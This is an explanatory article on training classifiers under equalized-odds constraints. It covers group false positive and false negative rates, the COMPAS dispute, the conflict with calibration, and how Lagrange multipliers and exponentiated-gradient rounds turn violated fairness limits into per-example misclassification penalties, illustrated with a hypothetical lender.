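# Training classifiers under equalized odds constraints: limits on false positive and false negative rates, enforced by misclassification penalties

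## Error rates, equalized odds and the limits a trainer can set

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and applicants who will not. A classifier meets the criterion when it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group of people, such as each race, sex or age band. One way to meet the criterion is to enforce it during training. The trainer sets a limit on the error rates, or on how much they may differ between groups. The training algorithm then repeatedly measures how far the current classifier exceeds the limit, and increases the penalty for the mistakes responsible until they become rarer.

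Much of the interest in group error rates comes from COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, as Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to be labeled low-risk, so both kinds of error favored white defendants.

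### Two ways of being wrong

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative, and the true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR. Which error harms the person being classified depends on what a positive label means. In lending it means approval, so a false negative wrongly denies the applicant a loan, while a false positive costs the lender money. In a detention decision it means "high risk", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a false positive is a person held in custody who would not have offended.

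Suppose a lender's classifier screens 2,000 applicants, split equally between Group A and Group B. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B would repay, and these applicants count as qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified people | 500 | 800 |
| FPR | 10% | 5% |
| False positives | 50 | 40 |
| FNR | 20% | 40% |
| False negatives | 100 | 80 |
| Positive labels | 450 | 160 |

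In total, the classifier makes 270 errors on 2,000 people, an error rate of 13.5%. The rate is lower in Group B (12%) than in Group A (15%), yet a qualified person in Group B is twice as likely to be rejected as one in Group A. The overall error rate doesn't reveal this difference because Group B has so few qualified people that wrongly rejecting them adds few errors to the total.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds to catch exactly this sort of disparity. Write Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the classifier's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Equalized odds holds when

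Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Group A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Group B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The case y = 0 gives equal FPR across groups, and y = 1 gives equal TPR and therefore equal FNR. Under equalized odds, once the true outcome is known, group membership gives no further information about the predicted label. The lender's classifier meets neither condition, since its FPR differs between groups by 5 percentage points and its FNR by 20.

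Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the case y = 1. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it places no constraint on how people who would default are treated. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) later used the name for equal FPR as well as for equal FNR. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) follows other authors in calling equal FPR "predictive equality". Chouldechova's "error rate balance" is the same as equalized odds.

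### The case against equal selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is a simpler criterion that requires only that each group receive positive labels at the same rate. The lender's classifier does not come close to meeting it, selecting 45% of Group A and 16% of Group B. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections from earlier work. First, equal selection rates do not guarantee fair treatment, since a lender could satisfy the criterion while selecting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. This can happen without malice when one group supplies little training data. Second, the criterion can forbid a perfect classifier. A lender who could foresee every repayment would select 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

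They also argued that equalized odds gives a lender a reason to collect data that predict well for every group, because a classifier under this constraint can perform no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst. In their case study of US credit scores, a lender kept 92.8% of the unconstrained profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under equal selection rates.

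If two groups have different base rates, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity (equal selection rates) only by selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate, the share of its cases that are truly positive. If the groups share the same FPR and TPR but differ in p, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which 10% of younger applicants and 33% of more experienced workers repay on time. The classifier in the example meets both criteria by selecting, in each group, 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

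Checking for equal selection rates doesn't require knowing the true outcomes, which is a large practical advantage. Bargh and colleagues give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on equal selection rates. Equalized odds needs trustworthy labels, and if past decisions or biased records corrupted the labels, the error rates computed from them are distorted too.

Passing the test also does not prove that a classifier is fair. Hardt and colleagues compare two imaginary scores. One combines a relevant record, such as driving history, with a proxy for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other uses only wealth, which determines repayment in that scenario and differs between groups. The two can produce identical statistics for score, outcome and group, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell them apart. Matsui Smola and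 Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when the groups' data differ, a model that passes any finite list of such comparisons still fails some other one. It therefore seems right to treat equalized odds as a defense against one specific harm, unequal error rates.

### The conflict with calibration

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica's findings that a high-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Both claims were true. When two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, a positive label is right less often in the group with the lower base rate, because more of its members are negatives and false positives make up a larger share of its positive labels. If both of the lender's groups have an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, a positive label is right 89% of the time in Group A (400 of 450) but only 67% of the time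 in Group B (160 of 240).

Chouldechova captured the link in one equation, where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive labels that are right:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% turn out positive in every group. Calibrated scores can have equal averages across groups, both for people who are actually positive and for people who are actually negative, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires the data to be close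 to one of those two cases.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show the conflict geometrically in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They plot FNR against FPR, computing both from average scores instead of label counts. Every calibrated score for a group then falls on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. For the lender's groups the slopes are 1 and 4. The lines cross only at the origin, so calibrated scores can have the same FPR and FNR in both groups only if they make no errors. Calibration is compatible with one error constraint, such as equal FNR, but their method for achieving this withholds the real prediction from randomly chosen people, and they call the result unsatisfactory themselves. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behavior is fixed, and argues that adjusting the stakes of the classification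 can then remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

A trainer's choice between equalized odds and calibration is partly technical. The method in Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues' *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) can enforce equalized odds but cannot take calibration as a constraint. Its constraints concern sets of people who stay the same throughout training, such as the qualified members of Group B. Calibration concerns the people who received a given score, and that set changes whenever the classifier does.

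### Cut-offs and curves

Many classifiers first compute a score and then label positive everyone above a decision cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more qualified people and lets in more unqualified ones, so TPR and FPR rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve traces this relation, with FPR on the horizontal axis, TPR on the vertical, and one point for each possible cut-off. Two simple formulas fit the lender's case closely:

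- Group A: TPR = FPR^0.10
- Group B: TPR = FPR^0.17

At an FPR of 10%, Group A's curve gives a TPR of about 79%. At 5%, Group B's gives about 60%.

Group A's curve lies above Group B's everywhere except at the two ends, so the score predicts repayment better in Group A than in Group B. On such a plot, as Hardt and colleagues read it, equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. The lender's curves meet only where the classifier refuses everybody or accepts everybody, so no choice of cut-offs, common or separate, gives a useful classifier with equalized odds. The lender can still satisfy equalized odds by deciding some of Group A's cases at random, which moves Group A below its curve to a point that Group B can also reach, such as an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 60%. The best error rates that equalized odds allows therefore lie on the lower curve, which is Group B's.

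Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR), and separate cut-offs can do that without randomization. To match Group A's TPR of 80%, Group B's cut-off must be lowered until its false positive rate (FPR) reaches about 27%. A single cut-off for both groups usually isn't enough. For a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds a gap in error rates at every common cut-off.

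### Three quantities that share the name "threshold"

The decision cut-off is one of three things that authors call a threshold, and it is the odd one out, being a setting of the classifier and not a limit on its behavior. The dispute over whether COMPAS scores should count as high risk above 4 or only above 7 was about a decision cut-off. (Chouldechova found a marked imbalance in error rates at both.)

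A gap tolerance, usually written ε or γ, is the largest difference in an error rate that the trainer will accept. The auditors described in Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) use such a tolerance when they compare a disparity with a fixed threshold. Anyone who quotes a tolerance also has to say which rates are being compared. Bechavod and colleagues compare two groups with each other. Cruz and colleagues compare every group with the worst-off one, which is equivalent when there are only two groups. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. The lender's classifier has an FNR of 40% in Group B, 20% in Group A and 25.7% overall, so the gap is 20 points between the groups but at most 14.3 points between either group and the overall rate. With a tolerance of 15 points, this classifier passes under Agarwal and colleagues'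 definition and fails under the other two.

A rate ceiling is an absolute upper limit, such as an FPR of at most 5% in every group. Such limits are older than the fairness literature. Neyman–Pearson classification, a standard problem in statistics, trains a classifier under a cap on its FPR. Businesses set similar caps, for example on how many honest customers a fraud detector may flag. A tolerance limits only the gap between groups, so a classifier with an FPR of 50% in both groups would satisfy any tolerance on FPR. The lender's classifier satisfies a 5-point tolerance on FPR but breaks a 5% ceiling, because Group A's FPR is 10%. Raising Group A's cut-off until its FPR is 5% meets the ceiling and leaves Group A with an FNR of about 26%, still 14 points lower than Group B's.

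Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, treat both types of limit as "rate constraints", which are conditions on how often a classifier makes positive or negative predictions on chosen parts of the data. They suggest leaving some slack when the aim is equality, and they warn that if one group is much harder to classify than another, requiring equal rates may leave a degenerate classifier as the only solution. A floor on each group's accuracy prevents this. They also explain that although adding a fixed penalty for unfairness to the training objective would be simpler, a trainer should state a limit because penalty weights interact, so the right weight for one goal depends on all the others. A requirement to find 80% of the true positives in India means the same thing whether it stands alone or next to a hundred similar requirements for other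 places.

### Where training fits in, and what counts as a round

There are two alternatives to constrained training. The first is to change the data before training, for example by reweighting or resampling it, after which any learning algorithm can use the result. But Ferrara notes that this can destroy legitimate predictive patterns, and Agarwal and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such data still showed substantial unfairness. The second is to adjust the trained model's predictions, typically with separate cut-offs for each group. This is often the only option when a vendor controls the model, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). However, it requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision and may miss the most accurate fair classifier. Constrained training can address accuracy and fairness together, and in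 Agarwal and colleagues' version the finished classifier does not need group membership as an input. But it requires access to the training process, and many methods work only with particular types of model. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% intervened during training, 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% adjusted the predictions.

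All the training methods work in rounds, but the papers define a round differently. For Agarwal and colleagues, it is an optimizer iteration in which the algorithm revises the penalties for mistakes and trains a completely new classifier with them. For Cruz and colleagues, it is a boosting step that adds one small decision tree to those already in the model. In both cases, a classifier may break the limits partway through training without harming anyone, since nobody has used it yet. For Bechavod and colleagues, a round is a decision about one person. The true outcome is revealed only if the decision is positive, since a lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Here the limits have to hold from the first round, when the learner has almost no data on the people it is classifying.

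## How a violated limit becomes a price on particular mistakes

The lender's classifier rejects 40% of the qualified applicants in Group B and 20% of those in Group A. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this because it weights every mistake equally. Constrained training uses a limit on a group's error rate to set the penalty for each mistake.

### Writing down the limits

Let h be a classifier and err(h) the share of people it labels wrongly. Let R(g, y) be the share of people in group g with true outcome y whom h labels positive, so that R(g, 1) is the group's TPR and R(g, 0) is its FPR. With a gap tolerance ε, measured against the whole population as Agarwal and colleagues measure it, the task is to minimize err(h) subject to

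R(g, y) − R(all, y) ≤ ε and R(all, y) − R(g, y) ≤ ε, for every group g and for y = 0 and y = 1.

Each rate needs two inequalities because it can be too high or too low, so two groups with two rates each give eight limits. Suppose the lender sets the tolerance at 10 percentage points. The overall TPR is 74.3%, and Group A's 80% is within the tolerance. Both groups' FPRs are within a few points of the overall 6.9%. Group B's TPR of 60% violates the only limit that fails, because it is 14.3 points below the overall rate, 4.3 points more than the tolerance allows.

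A rate ceiling is simpler to write. For example, an FPR of at most 5% in every group is R(g, 0) ≤ 0.05. One problem can contain both kinds of limit. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) consider a bank that protects itself by capping the share of future defaulters it approves. The bank also limits the gap between groups in how often it rejects people who would repay. Within those limits, it rejects as few people who would repay as it can.

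### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian combines the error and the limits in a single quantity. It takes the error and adds, for every limit k, the amount by which the classifier exceeds that limit, times a multiplier λₖ that cannot be negative:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ × (excess over limit k).

The excess is positive when the classifier breaks the limit and negative when the classifier is strictly within the limit. Each classifier can be judged by its worst-case L, the largest value L can reach as the multipliers vary. If a classifier breaks any limit, raising that limit's multiplier increases L without bound. If it meets every limit, L is largest when every multiplier is zero, and L then equals the error. So the classifier with the smallest worst-case L is the most accurate one within the limits.

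A computer cannot use an infinite multiplier, so Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers. They train a complete classifier in each round and adjust the multipliers between rounds. The multipliers stay fixed within a round, so L can be split into a separate penalty for each person.

### From a group's rate to one applicant's cost

Put a multiplier of 0.05 on the one limit that the lender's classifier breaks, and zero on the other seven. Then

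L = err(h) + 0.05 × (R(all, 1) − R(B, 1) − 0.10).

The final 0.10 is the tolerance. It is the same for every classifier, so it has no effect on which one is best. Everything else is a count of people divided by a fixed number:

- Each wrong label adds 1/2,000 to the error.
- Each qualified member of Group B who is accepted adds 1/200 to R(B, 1). Qualified members of B make up 0.10 of all applicants, so this equals 1/2,000 divided by 0.10.
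- Each qualified applicant from either group who is accepted adds 1/700 to R(all, 1), which is 1/2,000 divided by 0.35.

Multiplying through by 2,000 makes the penalty for an ordinary mistake 1. The penalty for accepting a qualified member of B is then −0.05/0.10 + 0.05/0.35, or −0.36, and the penalty for rejecting the same person is 1. The learner's choice depends on the difference between the two, so the effective penalty for rejection is 1.36. For a qualified member of A, the penalty is 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, for acceptance and again 1 for rejection, so the effective penalty for rejection is 0.86.

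Agarwal and colleagues give the general formula for equalized odds. They merge each pair of multipliers into one signed term λ(g, y), the multiplier for "rate too high" minus the multiplier for "rate too low". In the lender's case λ(B, 1) is −0.05, because Group B's TPR is too low. Write p(g, y) for the share of the training data that belongs to group g and has outcome y. For a person in group g with outcome y:

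- a negative label costs 1 if y = 1, and 0 if y = 0;
- a positive label costs 1 if y = 0, and 0 if y = 1, plus λ(g, y)/p(g, y) − [λ(A, y) + λ(B, y)]/p(all, y).

The correction changes the penalties in the direction that reduces the violation. If Group A's FPR were too high and λ(A, 0) were +0.05, the penalty for accepting an unqualified member would be 1.12 in A and 0.92 in B.

Dividing by p(g, y) raises the penalty for mistakes on small groups. One more rejection moves the FNR of B's 200 qualified members by half a point, but that of A's 500 by only a fifth of a point. A multiplier sets the penalty per unit of rate, so a mistake that moves the rate further gets a larger penalty. If the −0.05 multiplier had been on A's qualified members, the penalty for rejecting one of them would be 1.06, much less than the 1.36 for B. If only 20 of Group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified, the same multiplier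 on B would raise the penalty for each rejection to 5.81, and training would depend heavily on the records of 20 people.

The corrections also cancel out. They add 71 to the total cost of rejecting B's 200 qualified members and subtract 71 from the total for A's 500. So for a given outcome, a gap tolerance shifts cost from one group to the other without changing the total. With two groups, one number per outcome therefore determines all the costs, and Agarwal and colleagues can try a grid of values when they want a single classifier instead of a randomized one. With four groups, the grid needs six dimensions, which they consider too computationally demanding.

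### When the cost falls below zero

As the multiplier on B's limit rises, the cost of rejecting a qualified member of A keeps falling.

| λ(B, 1) | Cost of rejecting a qualified member of B | Cost of rejecting a qualified member of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.05 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| −0.20 | 2.43 | 0.43 |
| −0.35 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| −0.42 | 4.00 | −0.20 |

At −0.35, the learner's penalty is the same whether or not a qualified member of A gets a loan. Below −0.35, refusing the loan carries the lower penalty. Most learning programs accept only positive weights, so Agarwal and colleagues give each example the label with the lower penalty and a weight equal to the difference between the two penalties. At −0.42, the learner would receive A's qualified members as examples of people to reject, each with a weight of 0.20.

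*FairGrad* (2022) also rewrites the constrained problem, for fixed multipliers, as a weighted sum of group error rates, and it proves that a fair model sometimes requires negative weights. A negative weight rewards mistakes, because one way to equalize error rates is to make the better-served group worse off. A ceiling on an error rate can only raise penalties, so training with ceilings alone never rewards a mistake. For example, a ceiling on Group A's FPR with a multiplier of 0.05 raises the penalty for accepting an unqualified member of A from 1 to 1.20 and leaves all other penalties unchanged.

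When a learner uses each applicant's group and estimates the chance of repayment well, the penalties simply shift the cut-off for accepting each group. If wrongly rejecting someone carries a penalty of w and wrongly accepting someone carries a penalty of 1, the learner minimizes its expected penalty by accepting anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds 1/(1 + w). With a multiplier of −0.05, the cut-off drops from 50% to 42% for Group B and rises to 54% for Group A. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that the best classifier under an equal-opportunity penalty has this form, with a separate cut-off for each group. At −0.35, Group A's cut-off reaches 100% and the learner rejects almost everyone in the group. This breaks the limits in the other direction, so the multiplier has to move back toward zero.

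Similar penalties arise in a different kind of training. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, build classifiers out of short readable rules and use linear programming to decide which rules to add. When they limit the gap between two groups' errors on negative cases, solving the linear program gives a multiplier for each limit. The method then penalizes a candidate rule for each negative case it would wrongly accept in one group and rewards it for each such case in the other. Each penalty or reward equals the net multiplier divided by the number of negatives in that group.

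### Choosing the price by hand

A trainer could also leave out the limits and choose a penalty directly. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, did this in an early attempt to build equalized odds into training. Their goal was to minimize

error + d₁ × (FPR gap between the groups) + d₂ × (FNR gap between the groups),

with d₁ and d₂ fixed in advance. Error counts are hard to optimize, so they trained logistic regression with a proxy for each gap. For the FPR gap, they took the true negatives in each group, averaged their signed distance from the decision boundary, and penalized the difference between the two averages. One version used the absolute difference and the other its square. They started with a penalty weight of zero, raised it gradually and trained a new model at each value. They then kept the model that did best on the original goal, computed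 from real error counts on the training data, and tested it on fresh data. The results below are for the squared version with both gaps penalized, averaged over five random splits.

| Task (groups) | Accuracy, plain → penalized | FPR gap, in points | FNR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending (race) | 67.2% → 66.1% | 20 → 2 | 30 → 3 |
| Income above $50,000 (gender) | 80.0% → 78.3% | 8 → 0 | 39 → 9 |
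| Credit card default (gender) | 80.7% → 80.6% | 1 → 1 | 5 → 2 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 95.1% → 95.0% | 16 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

These are good results for such a simple method. On the COMPAS data, Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a finished model's predictions left FPR and FNR gaps of 1 point at 64.5% accuracy. Bechavod and Ligett reached the same gaps at 65.9% by applying a similar adjustment to their penalized model. A cruder scheme from Zafar and colleagues, which penalized mistakes differently for different groups, reduced the FPR gap to 1 point but left an FNR gap of 9. Bechavod and Ligett took the figures for both competing methods from Zafar and colleagues, whose tuning on the test data should have favored those methods.

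Bechavod and Ligett also constructed a case in which group membership matches the true outcome 90% of the time and a second feature matches it 80% of the time. An ordinary classifier uses only group membership, so the only way to repair its predictions after training is to replace them with coin flips. Penalized training switches to the second feature and satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 20%. They showed this switch using penalty weights of 0, 300 and 600. The method's main practical weakness is that the size of the remaining gap can't be predicted from the penalty weight. A lender who needs a gap below 5 points has to train at several weights and check each result.

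### When some weight gives the same answer, and when none does

The Lagrangian with its multipliers held fixed is also a penalized objective, so it would be natural to expect every limit to have a matching weight. Whether it does depends on the classifiers available. Suppose the lender can choose between only three:

| Classifier | Error | FNR gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| U (the current one) | 13.5% | 20 points |
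| V | 16.5% | 10 points |
| W | 18.0% | 0 points |

If the limit is a gap of at most 10 points, the answer is V. Minimizing error + w × gap never gives V, because V beats U only if w is above 0.30 and beats W only if w is below 0.15. As w rises past 0.225, the answer switches from U, which exceeds the limit, to W, which has more error than V and a smaller gap than the lender required.

Optimization specialists have long known about this problem. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) points out that many fairness methods amount to weighted sums, which can reach only trade-offs on the convex hull of the possible ones. V lies outside it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an equal-opportunity example with three policies, none of them better than another on every count. A weighted sum never selects the middle one.

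A matching weight exists when the problem is convex, which roughly means that a blend of two solutions is never worse than the two are on average. *FADE* (2021) proves that, for a family of least-squares predictors, every solution under fairness limits is also the solution for some set of penalty weights. Bechavod and Ligett's proxy problem is convex too, so any positive limit on their proxy gap has a matching weight. A limit on the real FPR gap may not have one, and there is generally no guarantee of one for neural networks.

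Randomized classifiers restore the equivalence between a limit and a penalty. If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and uses U on heads and W on tails, the expected error is 15.75% and the gap is 10 points, which is better than V. Agarwal and colleagues allow such mixtures for this reason, since a mixture's error and rates are averages of those of its classifiers. Menon and Williamson show that the problem then becomes a linear program, so some penalty weight achieves the same best value as the limit. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses this equivalence to turn an equal-opportunity limit into a penalized objective.

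Knowing the right weight may still not be enough. At w = 0.225, U, W and every mixture of them have the same penalized score, so a learner given that weight could return U, with its gap of 20 points, and have solved its problem correctly. Menon and Williamson warn about this and mention an extreme case in which every possible classifier ties. The limit is therefore needed to determine which mixture to use.

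Exact equality is a special case because a large penalty weight can approximate it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a lender penalized for a difference in TPR chooses the most profitable policy when the weight is zero, and approaches the policy with exactly equal rates as the weight grows without bound. A large weight doesn't help someone who wants to allow a difference of 10 points.

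### The argument for constraints, and the replies

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default in deep learning whenever a requirement is not negotiable. Their simplest example, a continuous version of the lender's three-classifier problem, is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin x equals ε. But a fixed penalty c changes the objective to cos x + c·sin x, which is dome-shaped, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. With c below 1, the minimum is where sin x is 1, which exceeds the limit, and with c above 1, it is where sin x is 0.

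They also object that, with a penalty, training may violate a requirement to gain a little accuracy, and nobody finds out whether the model complies until training is over. Their other objection is that finding a suitable penalty weight takes repeated runs. In one test, which required a neural network to use at most half of its connections, finding the weight took five rounds of retraining, while a method with adjustable multipliers needed a single run.

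In another test, the classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. With adjustable multipliers, they hit the target for 15 of 20 settings of the step size, which controls how fast the multipliers change. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, and neither task involved error rates across groups. Still, the lender would see the same pattern, with only a narrow range of useful weights between wide ranges that are too low or too high.

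Penalty weights can also be hard to tune in fairness work. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), researchers tried to tune a penalty on the difference in average scores between groups, using loan data split in 25 ways. Small increases in the weight often produced a model that predicted default for everyone or for no one, whatever the form of the penalty, and they gave up on tuning it for that dataset. Bechavod and Ligett had no such trouble with their four datasets, but a trainer can't know beforehand whether the problem will arise.

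One partial reply is to use older penalty methods, which penalize only the excess over a limit. Suppose the lender minimizes error + w × (gap above 10 points). U then scores 13.5 + 10w, V scores 16.5 and W scores 18, so every weight above 0.30 selects V. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) states the general rule that a penalty proportional to the excess can give the exact answer at a large enough finite weight, while a penalty on its square generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity. Ramirez and colleagues exempt these methods from their criticism. The failure therefore comes from penalizing the whole gap at a fixed rate, and a penalty that includes the limit is already close to a constraint.

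Ramirez and colleagues also respond to objections. They accept that a penalty suits a mild preference with no natural cut-off point, and that it may be adequate when nobody needs to guarantee a particular number. They also accept that a limit satisfied on training data can fail on new people, though penalties have the same weakness. Computing time is a weak objection, because adjustable multipliers added about 5% to a training run in one of their tests and under 2% in another.

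Cotter and colleagues state limits because a limit, unlike a weight, has a clear meaning of its own, and the same reasoning applies to ceilings. Fan and colleagues explain that each ceiling corresponds in theory to some ratio of penalties for the two kinds of mistake, but knowing the ceiling doesn't reveal the ratio, and the ceiling is easier to justify.

The most serious objection is that constrained problems are harder to solve. Even on the cosine example, the simplest way of adjusting the multiplier never converges, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp its changes to get the right answer. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, also prefer limits to penalties, but none of the algorithms they reviewed is guaranteed to work for neural networks whose error and fairness limits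 must both be estimated from samples of the data.

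## Raising and lowering the penalties round by round

A guarantee exists when a learner can train a new classifier from scratch every time the penalties change. Agarwal and colleagues obtained it by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses a classifier to minimize the Lagrangian L and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. The first player does best with a classifier that makes few errors and stays within the limits, while the second does best by putting weight on the limits that the classifier breaks. The game is solved when neither player can gain by changing its own choice. Each round here is one optimizer iteration.

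### The steps of a round

The algorithm keeps a running total θₖ for each limit k. All the totals start at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm turns the totals into multipliers with the formula λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). Here B is the cap on the sum of the multipliers and has nothing to do with Group B.
2. It converts the multipliers into a penalty for each label on each training example, and the learner trains a classifier on those penalties.
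3. It measures the new classifier's FPR and TPR in every group and works out the excess over each limit.
4. It averages all the classifiers trained so far into one mixture, averages the multipliers too, and tests whether to stop.
5. If the test fails, it adds the excess, times a step size η, to each running total.

The method is called "exponentiated gradient" because adding to a total multiplies its exponential. If classifiers break a limit round after round, that limit's multiplier takes up a growing share of the cap. If they stay within every limit, all the totals fall, and the multipliers shrink toward zero because the 1 in the denominator allows part of the cap to go unused.

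The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a preset accuracy ν against the other's average choice. To find the classifier player's gain, the algorithm trains one more classifier with the average multipliers and measures how far L falls. The multiplier player's best reply is to give the whole cap to the multiplier for the limit that the mixture exceeds most, or to set every multiplier to zero if the mixture exceeds none.

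### The lender's first rounds

This example uses U and W again and assumes the learner can choose only between them. U is the lender's current classifier. W has an error of 18% and a TPR of 70% in both groups, with an FPR of 10% in Group A and 12.5% in Group B. The tolerance is still 10 points from the overall rate. The illustrative trace below uses a cap of 5 and a step size of 2.

| Round | Penalty for rejecting a qualified member of B | Same for A | Classifier trained | Error of the mixture so far | Group B's TPR below the overall TPR |
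|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | U | 13.5% | 14.3 points |
| 2 | 3.57 | −0.03 | W | 15.8% | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 3.50 | 0.00 | W | 16.5% | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 3.42 | 0.03 | W | 16.9% | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 3.32 | 0.07 | U | 16.2% | 5.7 points |

In round 1 all eight multipliers equal 5/9. Each multiplier for "rate too high" cancels the one for "rate too low", so they don't affect the penalties, and the first classifier is always the one that ordinary training would produce, in this case U. U exceeds one limit by 4.3 points, so the penalty for rejecting a qualified member of Group B more than triples, and W now has a lower total penalty than U. W stays within every limit, so the penalties ease a little each round until U has the lower total again in round 5.

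By round 3 the mixture meets all eight limits, but the algorithm is far from stopping. The multiplier player could still gain 0.42 by setting every multiplier to zero, because the average multipliers are large for limits that the mixture meets easily. Those averages take many more rounds to shrink.

The best mixture uses U for 70% of applicants and W for 30%. Its error is 14.85%, compared with 16.5% for V, the classifier that no fixed penalty could reach. Group B's TPR is 63%, exactly 10 points below the overall 73%. The individual rounds may switch between U and W indefinitely, but their average approaches this mixture.

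### How many rounds it takes

The multiplier updates have a property known as "no regret": over many rounds they do nearly as well as the best fixed multipliers would have done in hindsight. The step size has to strike a balance. Small steps take a long time to move weight to the right limits, while large steps overshoot. With the best fixed step size for a given ν, Agarwal and colleagues prove that for equalized odds the algorithm stops within

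16B² log(4|A| + 1)/ν²

rounds, where |A| is the number of groups and the logarithm is natural. The 4|A| counts the limits, four per group. Because it sits inside a logarithm, extra groups cost little, and going from two groups to four raises the bound by only 29%. The cap and the accuracy matter far more, since doubling B or halving ν quadruples the bound.

With two groups, a cap of 100 and ν = 0.01, the bound comes to about 3.5 billion rounds. Fairlearn, an open-source library that grew out of the paper's code, runs at most 50 rounds by default, with an initial step size of 2 and a cap of 100. So few rounds can be enough partly because, after each one, Fairlearn solves a small optimization problem over all mixtures of the classifiers found so far, instead of weighting them equally. In the lender's case, it would have U and W after two rounds and could find the 70/30 mixture immediately.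 Fairlearn also sets ν automatically from the statistical uncertainty in the measured error.

If a run reaches its 50th round without passing the test, the guarantee still holds, but with the gap it reached in place of ν. The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method, *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the step size and tolerance, and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation for large datasets or complex models.

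### What the guarantee covers

When the algorithm stops, its mixture has a training error at most 2ν above that of the best mixture within the limits. The mixture may exceed a limit on the training data, but by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

The second bound follows from the game. If the mixture exceeds a limit by v, the multiplier player could put the entire cap B on that limit, making the penalty B × v. Near the solution, this penalty is at most 2ν more than the reduction in error that the classifier player gets by breaking the limit. Error rates run from 0 to 1, so the reduction is at most 1 and B × v is at most 1 + 2ν. For the lender, the reduction is at most 0.35, because rejecting everybody satisfies equalized odds with an error of 35%.

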